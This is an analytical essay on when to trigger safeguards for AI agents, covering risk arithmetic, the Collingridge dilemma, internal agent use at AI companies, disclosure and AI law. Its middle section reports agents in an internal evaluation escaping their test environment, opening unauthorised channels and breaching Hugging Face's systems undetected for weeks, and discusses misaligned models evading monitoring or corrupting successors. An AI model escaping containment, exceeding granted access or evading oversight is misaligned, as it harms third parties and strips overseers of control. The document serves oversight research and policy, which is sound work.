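Here C is the cost of the safeguards, L is the harm, p is the current probability of danger, s is the chance that the signal will appear, and q is the chance that a dangerous model produces the signal. Early safeguards avert a fraction a of the harm, and late safeguards avert a fraction b. The left side is the expected saving on safeguards from waiting, and the right side is the expected extra harm from waiting. With the numbers above, the two sides are equal when late safeguards avert about 62% of the harm.

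The best choice also depends on what the safeguards cost. Even if late safeguards avert only 30% of the harm, waiting becomes the better choice once safeguards cost more than about $18 million. Above about $26 million, doing nothing has the lowest expected cost. At $1 million, acting on the test is much cheaper than waiting in both columns of the table, which supports Bajrai and Azhar's view that easy, reversible measures can begin on weak evidence.

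The calculation counts all of the harm, whoever suffers it. A developer that expected to pay for only a fifth of the harm would face an expected cost of $11 million if it acted early and $5 million if it did nothing. It would therefore keep asking for better evidence long after society as a whole had reason to act.

### What a clean record proves

Most sessions with an agent end without a serious failure, and a developer will want to count them as evidence that the agent is safe. If the failure rate is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of n sessions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so after n sessions without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the approximation is good for n above 30.

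A thousand clean sessions put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate. At a million sessions a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 3,000 failures a day. The developer would need three million clean sessions to lower the limit to one in a million. Most products could reach that number only through wide deployment, which would expose customers to the risk before the developer could show that it was small.

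The rule also requires the sessions to be alike. Suppose 10,000 clean sessions came from 50 companies, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on how a company has set it up. The developer has in effect tested only 50 set-ups, and can conclude only that fewer than about 6% of set-ups fail, rather than that fewer than 0.03% of sessions do. The developer also has to restart the count after introducing a new model or a new tool.

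A clean record also means little if nobody was looking for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects, how many patients it included and how long it followed them. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about a burglary survey. If no respondent reports a burglary, the city is more likely to be free of them when 99% of residents answered than when 10% did. For agents, if a monitor notices only one failure in ten, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 30/n.

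The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of the failure rate. Drug regulators use the rule to assign a frequency to some side effects found only after approval, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make them look more common than they are. An agent with 300 clean sessions could fail in 1% of sessions, or far less often.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate rare failures before deployment. A model may refuse a dangerous request nearly every time and still comply once in ten thousand attempts. Instead of recording whether a single answer was harmful, the researchers measured the probability of a harmful answer to each query. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n queries is

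1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises predictably as the number of queries grows. Their method fits a line to mathematically transformed data from the ten riskiest queries in a small test, then extends the line to a larger number of queries. They tried it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of the riskiest query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

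This method gives some of the evidence that deployment would, as early as a test does. But its forecasts can be off by a factor of ten, so a forecast failure rate of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. The method also assumes that real users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers, and it can forecast only failures that somebody has thought to define. An agent that takes hundreds of steps in a company's own systems is harder to sample than a model that answers one question.

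### Harms that grow with use and harms that need one agent

The lead-time formula suits harms that grow with use. If agents occasionally delete records or mislead customers, the total damage rises with the number of agents, and society can tolerate a little of it while people learn. The Carnegie Endowment considers if-then commitments a poor fit for risks that build up over many small incidents, and suggests that noticing such risks and reacting may be best. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes a related point about deployments that a developer can quickly change. Such deployments let the developer gather evidence of safety while remaining able to intervene, but this mainly helps with risks that escalate continuously.

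A single agent could cause other harms, for example by breaking into the control system of a power grid. For these harms N_h is 1, so no threshold on the number of agents can give any warning. The number still matters because each agent adds to the chance of harm. If each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.1% with a thousand agents and 63% with a million.

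Deployment experience cannot show that the risk of a catastrophe is small enough. To keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe among a million agents below 1%, each agent's yearly chance of causing one has to be below about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 300 million agent-years of operation without a catastrophe. Decisions about catastrophic harms therefore have to rest mainly on capability tests, even when the tests' likelihood ratio is only 3.

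The Frontier Model Forum notes that misuse by people with few resources typically becomes a significant concern only after wide deployment, so developers can deal with it closer to release. A model that can act autonomously or deceive its testers may be dangerous earlier, while it is still inside the company. A model that would be especially useful to a sophisticated adversary may also be dangerous earlier, because the adversary might steal it during training.

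### Jumps and overlapping signals

A new model can suddenly change the harmful level, N_h. If each agent becomes twice as dangerous, N_h halves and the regulator loses one doubling time of warning. In the first example, where use doubles every six months and the threshold is a tenth of the harmful level, a tenfold rise in the danger per agent would remove all 20 months of warning even if use did not grow. Results on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network showed that tested ability can jump.

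Capability tests are much better than usage counts at catching these jumps. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers that track easily measured "leading indicators" during training, such as benchmark scores and how well the model predicts text. Nobody can yet reliably infer real-world abilities from these numbers, but a sharp break from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to test more thoroughly. Comparing the model with older ones using mostly automated tests takes days, and testing for specific dangerous skills takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. A regulator that received the results promptly could lower its deployment threshold before many customers had the new model.

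Combining two signals that agree can also lead to errors. Multiplying the ratios of the test and the deployment signal gives 3 × 20 = 60, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to 87%. This is valid only if the signals are independent given whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the alarming test led the company to monitor its agents more closely, which turned up the deployment signal in 16% of harmless models instead of 4%. The signal's ratio falls from 20 to 5, and the two signals together give a probability of only about 63%, less than the deployment signal gave alone in the earlier example. The advantage of waiting also falls, from $1.7 million to $0.8 million in the case where late safeguards avert 70% of the harm.

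Safeguards that a developer adds after a test can also hide a danger by keeping the deployment signal from appearing. A year without that signal is then poor evidence that the test was a false alarm.

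## Why responses become harder once agents are widely used

The lead-time formula uses the same response time whether an agent has a thousand users or twenty million. A response probably takes longer with twenty million, because by then companies have built their work around the agent and have something to lose. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), using examples from technologies of that time.

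### The dilemma of control

Collingridge argued that people can prevent a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early on they can change it, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

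*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee how cars would affect the air or the oil supply. By Collingridge's time the damage was obvious and change was difficult. Technologies come to depend on one another as they develop, so changing one means changing many others, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment. A country that wanted fewer cars in 1980 would have had to change its roads and suburbs too.

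Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he concentrated on keeping later change possible. He recommended making decisions "corrigible", meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and at little expense. He also advised keeping several options open to avoid depending on any one technology. He regarded long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure as signs of inflexibility, and found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

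By these signs, an agent is flexible for the company that uses it, which can cancel a subscription in minutes, but inflexible for the developer, which has to build data centres well ahead of demand that it can only guess at. Collingridge called one danger of such guesses the hedging circle. Electricity planners assumed high demand to be on the safe side and expanded supply to meet it. Consumers then adjusted to the plentiful supply, which created the demand that the planners had assumed. A developer with expensive data centres presumably has a similar motive to make sure that customers use them.

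Waiting until agents are widely used before triggering a response gives governments time to learn about the risks, but it makes the response harder to carry out. Suppose a government decides that once 5 million people use a certain kind of agent, a person must approve every irreversible action it takes. At 50,000 users, this would mean changing the settings of a small product. At 5 million, thousands of companies would have to find reviewers and slow down services that their customers rely on, and all would have a reason to ask for a delay.

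### What could entrench agents

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists the need to change workflows among the reasons AI affects the economy slowly. A company that took two years to reorganise around an agent is unlikely to return to its old arrangements in a month, so slow adoption may also mean slow withdrawal. The evidence that companies have begun to reorganise comes mostly from software. For example, about a third of respondents to VentureBeat's August survey already let agents make some unreviewed changes to live systems. A rule requiring review would give those companies work that none of their staff now does, but the survey does not show how long they would take to change back.

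Staff may also lose the skills that the old way of working required. The SWE-chat sessions and Anthropic's June study both showed agents doing much of the work that programmers used to do themselves. Programmers who work this way get less practice, and beginners may never learn to program without an agent. But neither study tested how people performed without one, so the findings are evidence of less practice rather than of lost skill. A company could learn more by switching off its agents for a day and seeing what its staff can still do.

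Connected software is another obstacle. Stein's count of public agent tools roughly indicates how many connections customers could build. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests how long it can take to add safeguards to work already under way. The company controlled the model and employed the people using it, yet many workloads were still on hold 11 days after it announced stricter security rules. A regulator that imposed similar rules on thousands of customers should expect to wait longer. Replacing a single model may be easier, since software such as OpenClaw lets users switch models and keep their agents.

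Commercial interests also grow with use. Parson writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms are delayed and shared. The companies that profit are therefore likely to organise sooner than the people who might be harmed. Genus and Stirling explain that competition makes this worse when rivals put all their effort into improving one technology and stop looking for alternatives. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that fear of falling behind is now driving AI adoption. They compare it with the age of steam, when factory owners dismissed safety rules, arguing that technology was changing too fast to regulate. Boilers were still regularly killing people at the start of the twentieth century.

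That comparison is an argument and does not measure agents. The Codex figures are more direct evidence of what is at stake, because a strict limit on agents could have affected most of the text and code that OpenAI's models produced for outside organisations. Wide use also makes many safeguards more expensive, which gives developers a stronger incentive not to declare that a threshold has been crossed.

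The evidence is weakest on whether users would object. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) argues in general terms that people quickly get used to new tools and then expect better ones. A rule requiring approval of every action would affect experienced Claude Code users the worst, since they rely most on automatic approval. But usage records cannot show whether those users would protest, switch to a rival or accept the rule.

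### Objections and counterexamples

The claim that widely used agents will be hard to control rests largely on analogy with older technologies, some of which turned out to be easier to control than Collingridge expected. Parson argues from history against the most extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma, in which control always comes too early or too late. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then made manufacturers clean them up. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma, but Parson considers its safety record a remarkable success. The United States has had one large commercial reactor accident, at Three Mile Island, with a projected death toll of zero. Nobody could reliably calculate the risks, but there were few reactors, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules.

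Parson finds that societies manage risks better when the way a technology causes harm is familiar, even if the technology is new. They do worse when the mechanism is new, when the harm depends on how people choose to use the technology, or when one name covers many different things, as "artificial intelligence" does. Some harms from agents have familiar causes. The PocketOS deletion resulted from an overly powerful credential and badly placed backups, both of which engineers know how to prevent, so a late response to such accidents could still work. Some teams of agents also miss sepsis cases that a single agent would catch. This problem is newer, and researchers have only begun to test remedies.

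Developers' control over hosted models is also a reason for optimism. A few companies run the leading models, and each can change a model or withdraw a feature for all its customers at once, which no car manufacturer could have done in 1980. Developers lack this control over open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

Leaded petrol is a counterexample to the other half of the dilemma. Experts warned about it in the 1920s, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, so ignorance was not the whole problem. Genus and Stirling describe how the findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Countries eventually abandoned the fuel, completing the worldwide phase-out in 2021 after a 20-year campaign. The UN News article *End of leaded fuel use a ‘milestone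 for multilateralism’* reports that this should prevent more than a million premature deaths a year. An entrenched technology can be changed, but this change came about a century after the first warnings. The mistaken limit is also a reason not to let one dominant expert, or the company that sells an agent, set the threshold alone.

Software has often changed faster. When worms spread through the internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws and got better at distributing fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan note that this worked without restricting access to the internet, though they admit that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Drug regulators also sometimes withdraw medicines already in wide use.

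Other critics, according to Genus and Stirling, object that Collingridge treated technology as separate from society, as if someone outside could steer it. Genus and Stirling add that his preference for small steps doesn't suit problems like climate change, which need large and urgent ones. They also fault him for not explaining how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people could influence decisions against more powerful interests. This last criticism matters most for agents, because the people whose records an agent deletes are often not its users, and so have no say in when to act if the threshold is based on the number of users.

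Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was also vague about what counts as "early" and "late". A regulator, however, has to choose a numerical threshold. User counts alone cannot show when control becomes difficult, so it would help to measure entrenchment directly, for instance by asking companies how long they could operate without their agents.

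### Acting before agents are entrenched

One remedy is to agree on the response before agents are widely used, when companies have less to lose. Parson favours early controls even under deep uncertainty, as long as regulators can tighten or loosen them later. He concedes that this would move some authority from democratic bodies to technical ones. But the temptation to break an early commitment may be much stronger later. Anthropic's implied commitment to pause, for example, lasted less than two and a half years.

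A law would bind companies more firmly. Kapoor and Narayanan want a stronger justification for rules that restrict activity before harm has occurred, burden companies for what others do with their products, or bypass the normal process of government. A conditional rule that a legislature passes in advance would at least go through that process, unlike an emergency order issued after a disaster.

Reversible rollouts apply Collingridge's remedy more directly. A company could introduce an agent in one department at a time, give it credentials that expire, and have staff do the work by hand often enough to remember how. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that a company cannot decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out.

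Suppose a company can keep a manual fallback for $5,000 a month, which would reduce the cost of losing its agent from $1 million to $200,000. Over two years, the fallback would cost $120,000 and save $800,000 if the company lost the agent, so it is worth buying only if the chance of that loss is above 15%. Croy argues that prediction comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could foresee far more about the electric car than people in 1908 could about the car. Tests and early incidents are unlikely to establish whether the company's chance is 14% or 16%, but they might distinguish 2% from 30%.

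Reversing a decision also depends on noticing the mistake. Torreggiani and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's account, the agents that broke into Hugging Face first opened unauthorised channels in May 2026. OpenAI did not detect this until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. A mistake that takes about two months to discover is hardly corrigible by Collingridge's definition, even if the company can then stop the agents immediately. Ending a rollout also cannot undo a harm such as a death.

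A different approach is to prepare society for capabilities that will spread anyway. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends this as a complement to measures that change what AI can do. The policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the time for adaptation is limited because the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls quickly, even though the best model costs more to train each year. A capability that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Keeping it from criminals indefinitely would require ever more intrusive controls, and they would work less and less well.

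Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. Governments could use this time to help operators of power grids and other infrastructure strengthen their defences, and to plan for recovery from large cyberattacks. To guard against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, fund broadly effective vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. They could also lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier or delaying the release of models that have them.

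The length of the buffer is uncertain. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. This is compatible with Toner's estimate of a couple of years, which covers the time until a model can run on a laptop, because theirs also counts models that customers can use through a developer's API. If the shorter gap is the relevant one, most preparation has to start before the dangerous model exists. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments have neglected this preparation because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive branch can restrict a few AI companies on its own.

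Toner acknowledges that a buffer could be too short if AI advances very fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking. Her argument also covers only misuse by people, such as a criminal using an agent to attack a power grid, and not attacks that an agent carries out on its own initiative.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a partial example of a buffer, the time defenders have to prepare before dangerous abilities become widely available. The company warned publicly before the release and then limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, which gave defenders more time. In December, almost four months after the first warning, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. A trigger based on widespread use of such abilities would have given defenders no buffer, because it would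 have come after the buffer ended.

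## Agents used inside AI companies

Most deployment indicators described so far count things outside the developer, such as customers, the tokens they use and the code they publish. These counts are all zero for an unreleased model, but its developer may still run thousands of agents on it and give them access to the company's source code, computing clusters and other models.

Mehta's formula multiplies capability by autonomy and reach, so an unreleased model scores zero if reach means the number of customers. The model could still be dangerous because of its reach inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might start a rogue deployment within its developer or try to corrupt its successor, neither of which requires customers.

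### The Hugging Face incident

In the clearest case, in July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation left their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that existed only inside the company, and that the prototype led the effort.

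No one could have foreseen this from public adoption figures, because the prototype had no customers. Figures on customers' use of Sol would have covered a model running with OpenAI's production safeguards, which the company did not apply in the same form to models under evaluation. Tests of a finished model would have come too late, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development, as Apollo Research points out.

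OpenAI's own monitoring did little better. According to Forlini, the main activity began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal tool raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later. The company has since conceded that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response, which suggests that some of the evidence existed but nobody had specified what response it should trigger.

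OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each piece of affected work to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It reported that on 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. That period does not include the earlier activity, which went back to May.

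OpenAI also created what amounts to a trigger for internal use. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies an indicator, a threshold, a response and who is responsible, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

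The company aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the system flagging something, so a pause should follow within about an hour. In July, the first alert came 11 days after the main activity began. However, the new target covers only the time after the system flags a problem, and the July failure was mostly one of detection.

Internal use can provide useful warnings when a company keeps it small and watches it closely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of another unreleased model. This use exposed failures the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access until it had added safeguards.

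### What developers disclose

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how its staff use agents. It reported that the median active user in its research department used 56 times as many Codex tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the legal department's use grew to 13 times its November level. The research department's use therefore doubled about every five weeks. The total number of Codex users took up to twice as long to double, although that figure counts people rather than tokens per person.

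In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated research intern, which it describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also disclosed that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warns against reading this to mean that research is going three times as fast. The ratio measures how long agents run, so an agent stuck overnight adds as much to the total as one that finishes an experiment.

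OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* (2026) came closer to measuring results. Researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models.

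The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. These amounts show that agents do a great deal of work inside the company, but dollars are an awkward unit for a trigger. OpenAI calculated the amounts at list prices, so halving the prices would halve the amounts even if the agents did the same work. The median also doesn't reflect the heaviest users, who spend almost ten times as much and presumably run the most agents at once. Neither spending nor success rates show what the agents had permission to change.

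Less is public about how capable the unreleased models are. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, and some may have wanted to influence the debates they described. But there is public evidence that the models are powerful, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

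According to Mills, some of the debate is about whether to keep frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. One version would let outsiders use products in fields such as science and mathematics while the most advanced models stayed inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If a developer kept its most capable model internal, a trigger based on release would never fire for that model. A count of customers would show who used the products, but not how many agents ran behind them or what those agents could access.

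### California's summaries and Anthropic's Risk Reports

According to a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), California's frontier AI law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess risks and safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company.

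If use per researcher doubles every five weeks, the pace OpenAI has reported, it grows more than fivefold in the three months between summaries. The law also leaves the content of the summaries largely to the developer. Mayer Brown lists no required count of agents, permissions or computing power, so a summary could comply without giving a regulator anything to compare with a threshold. The more detailed transparency report is due only when a developer makes a new model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company never requires one.

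SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, and to state whether the incident involved internal use. The Hugging Face incident might not qualify. Most of the definitions require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer would be the first to judge.

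Even a clear duty to report would not have revealed the Hugging Face incident sooner, because the delay came before OpenAI found the evidence, and the company went public the next day. The penalties are also modest. A large developer pays at most $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI's heaviest individual users would spend on agents in about six weeks.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the company's internal models as well as its public ones, and METR has reviewed the sections on automated research. It judged that the evidence in the February 2026 report did not adequately support the conclusion. METR (2026) considered a survey of how staff used the model weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. The report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and its own monitoring for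 signs that research was speeding up.

The August report shows how much a public version can leave out. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress, and the public version described a large speed-up that fell short of this threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

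Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, but readers could not tell from it that the estimate was almost at the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It added that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The second finding matters more for a trigger, because an early warning is supposed to fire while the risk is still low.

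### Assessors inside the companies

METR could make these comparisons because Anthropic had given it internal access. Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at the company. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

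The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. Whether the estimate crossed a threshold of two would therefore have depended on the method. METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's systems, but the main difficulty was interpreting the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

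OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company, and their remit includes internal use, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will look for models that try to subvert oversight of themselves or their successors. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses after training to find problems such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

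This is much more than outsiders had before, but less than OpenAI promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. According to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with staff who have not been approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of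 assessors but argues that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

Access to employees matters because they can describe practices that no record shows, such as routinely approving an agent's requests without reading them. But the short contracts may be a bigger problem for a trigger. Internal use of agents can change within weeks, so an assessment that ends in the spring would reveal little about a model that the company starts using in the summer. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated periodically, independently of any release, which would avoid this problem. The exercise assesses companies rather than particular models, and developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI.

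### Indicators a developer could report

Internal use is in one respect the easiest kind to measure, because developers should know every computer, owned or rented, on which their unreleased models run. They lose track of agents that run on open-weight models or inside other companies' products. Developers could produce the counts below each month at little expense. Each count would need a separate line for unreleased models, since a company-wide total could stay steady while staff moved their work from a public model to a much stronger unreleased one.

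| Indicator | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Agents running at once, and agent workdays per human workday | Stuck agents count as much as productive ones |
| Permissions | Agents that can reach the internet, change training code or read model weights | Agents may gain access that nobody granted |
| Share of research work | Tasks that agents complete without help, by type and length | Staff may hand over harder tasks as agents improve |
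| Computing spent | Share of the company's computing power used by agents and the experiments they start | More efficient agents may do more work with less |

Permissions should have the strictest threshold, because a single agent is enough to cause some harms. A developer could require a person to review every change an agent makes to the training of a later model, starting with the first agent that can make one. The developer would also have to record what agents actually access and investigate any difference from their approved permissions. In July, OpenAI's agents reached systems that nobody had authorised them to use, which a list of approved permissions would not have shown.

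For the other indicators, the threshold can be a level at which the company must explain itself to someone. Suppose OpenAI had agreed to an independent review of its monitoring once agents completed half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. The share rose by 23 percentage points in the seven months to October. At that pace, it would go from 46% to 50% in about five weeks. A monthly report would show that the threshold had been crossed soon after it happened, but a quarterly report might not show it for up to three months.

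The success rate should not be the only figure that can trigger the review. If researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work, the rate may stay at 46% while agents take over much more of the research. Agent workdays and computing power would still rise, so a threshold on either could also trigger the review.

### Trade secrets

Developers can object that such figures would help their rivals. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern has some merit, because disclosure would make everyone less safe if a rival used the information to build dangerous models sooner. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public could not check the published conclusions.

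The objection applies to some figures more than others. Evidence about why research is speeding up could reveal which methods work. How a company divides computing power between agents and training might reveal its plans. But the number of agents that can change training code reveals very little about how to build a better model, and it would help an attacker less than a list of those agents and their credentials. OpenAI has already published its agents' running time, success rates and spending, so it evidently thinks it can disclose those without losing its lead.

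A developer could publish a range for sensitive figures and give the exact numbers to a regulator or an assessor. SB 53 already works partly this way, since developers send summaries of internal risk to a state office. Mayer Brown notes that developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but must explain the reason where possible and keep the full text for five years. The state could then compare the full text with the public version if a dispute arises.

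A trigger needs even less disclosure, because the assessor only has to confirm whether the company has crossed the threshold. But a plain yes or no would have hidden the estimate of 1.97 in Anthropic's August report. A better rule would have the assessor publish how near the estimate is to the threshold and how uncertain it is, without the evidence behind it. The developer should not have the final say over that statement. METR's agreement with Anthropic included a useful protection that let METR disclose that the company had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

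## User and revenue thresholds in AI law

Several laws already base AI companies' duties on a number the company can look up, such as its training compute, revenue or number of users. Revenue and user numbers describe deployment, so these laws offer some early experience with deployment thresholds, although none of them uses the number of agents as a threshold.

### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" extra duties to test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" needed for this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and Annex XIII lists seven criteria for doing so. Four are the model's size, training data, training compute, and types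 of input and output. The fifth covers benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The last two are the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users.

Of the annex's seven criteria, only reach has a numerical threshold. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption settles only that criterion, and the annex gives no weights, so passing 10,000 does not seem to trigger anything on its own. The annex brings tested ability, tools and reach into a single decision, but the Commission must decide how to combine them. The tools it covers are those available to the model, which may differ a great deal from the permissions a customer gives an agent.

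The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a compute threshold and a revenue threshold for frontier AI developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical incidents. Large ones must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and send the state government summaries about internal use.

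A framework under SB 53 must describe how the developer defines and assesses capability thresholds. Whether a developer must define these thresholds therefore depends on its revenue. A developer with $499 million in revenue would have no duty under the law to do so, however dangerous its model.

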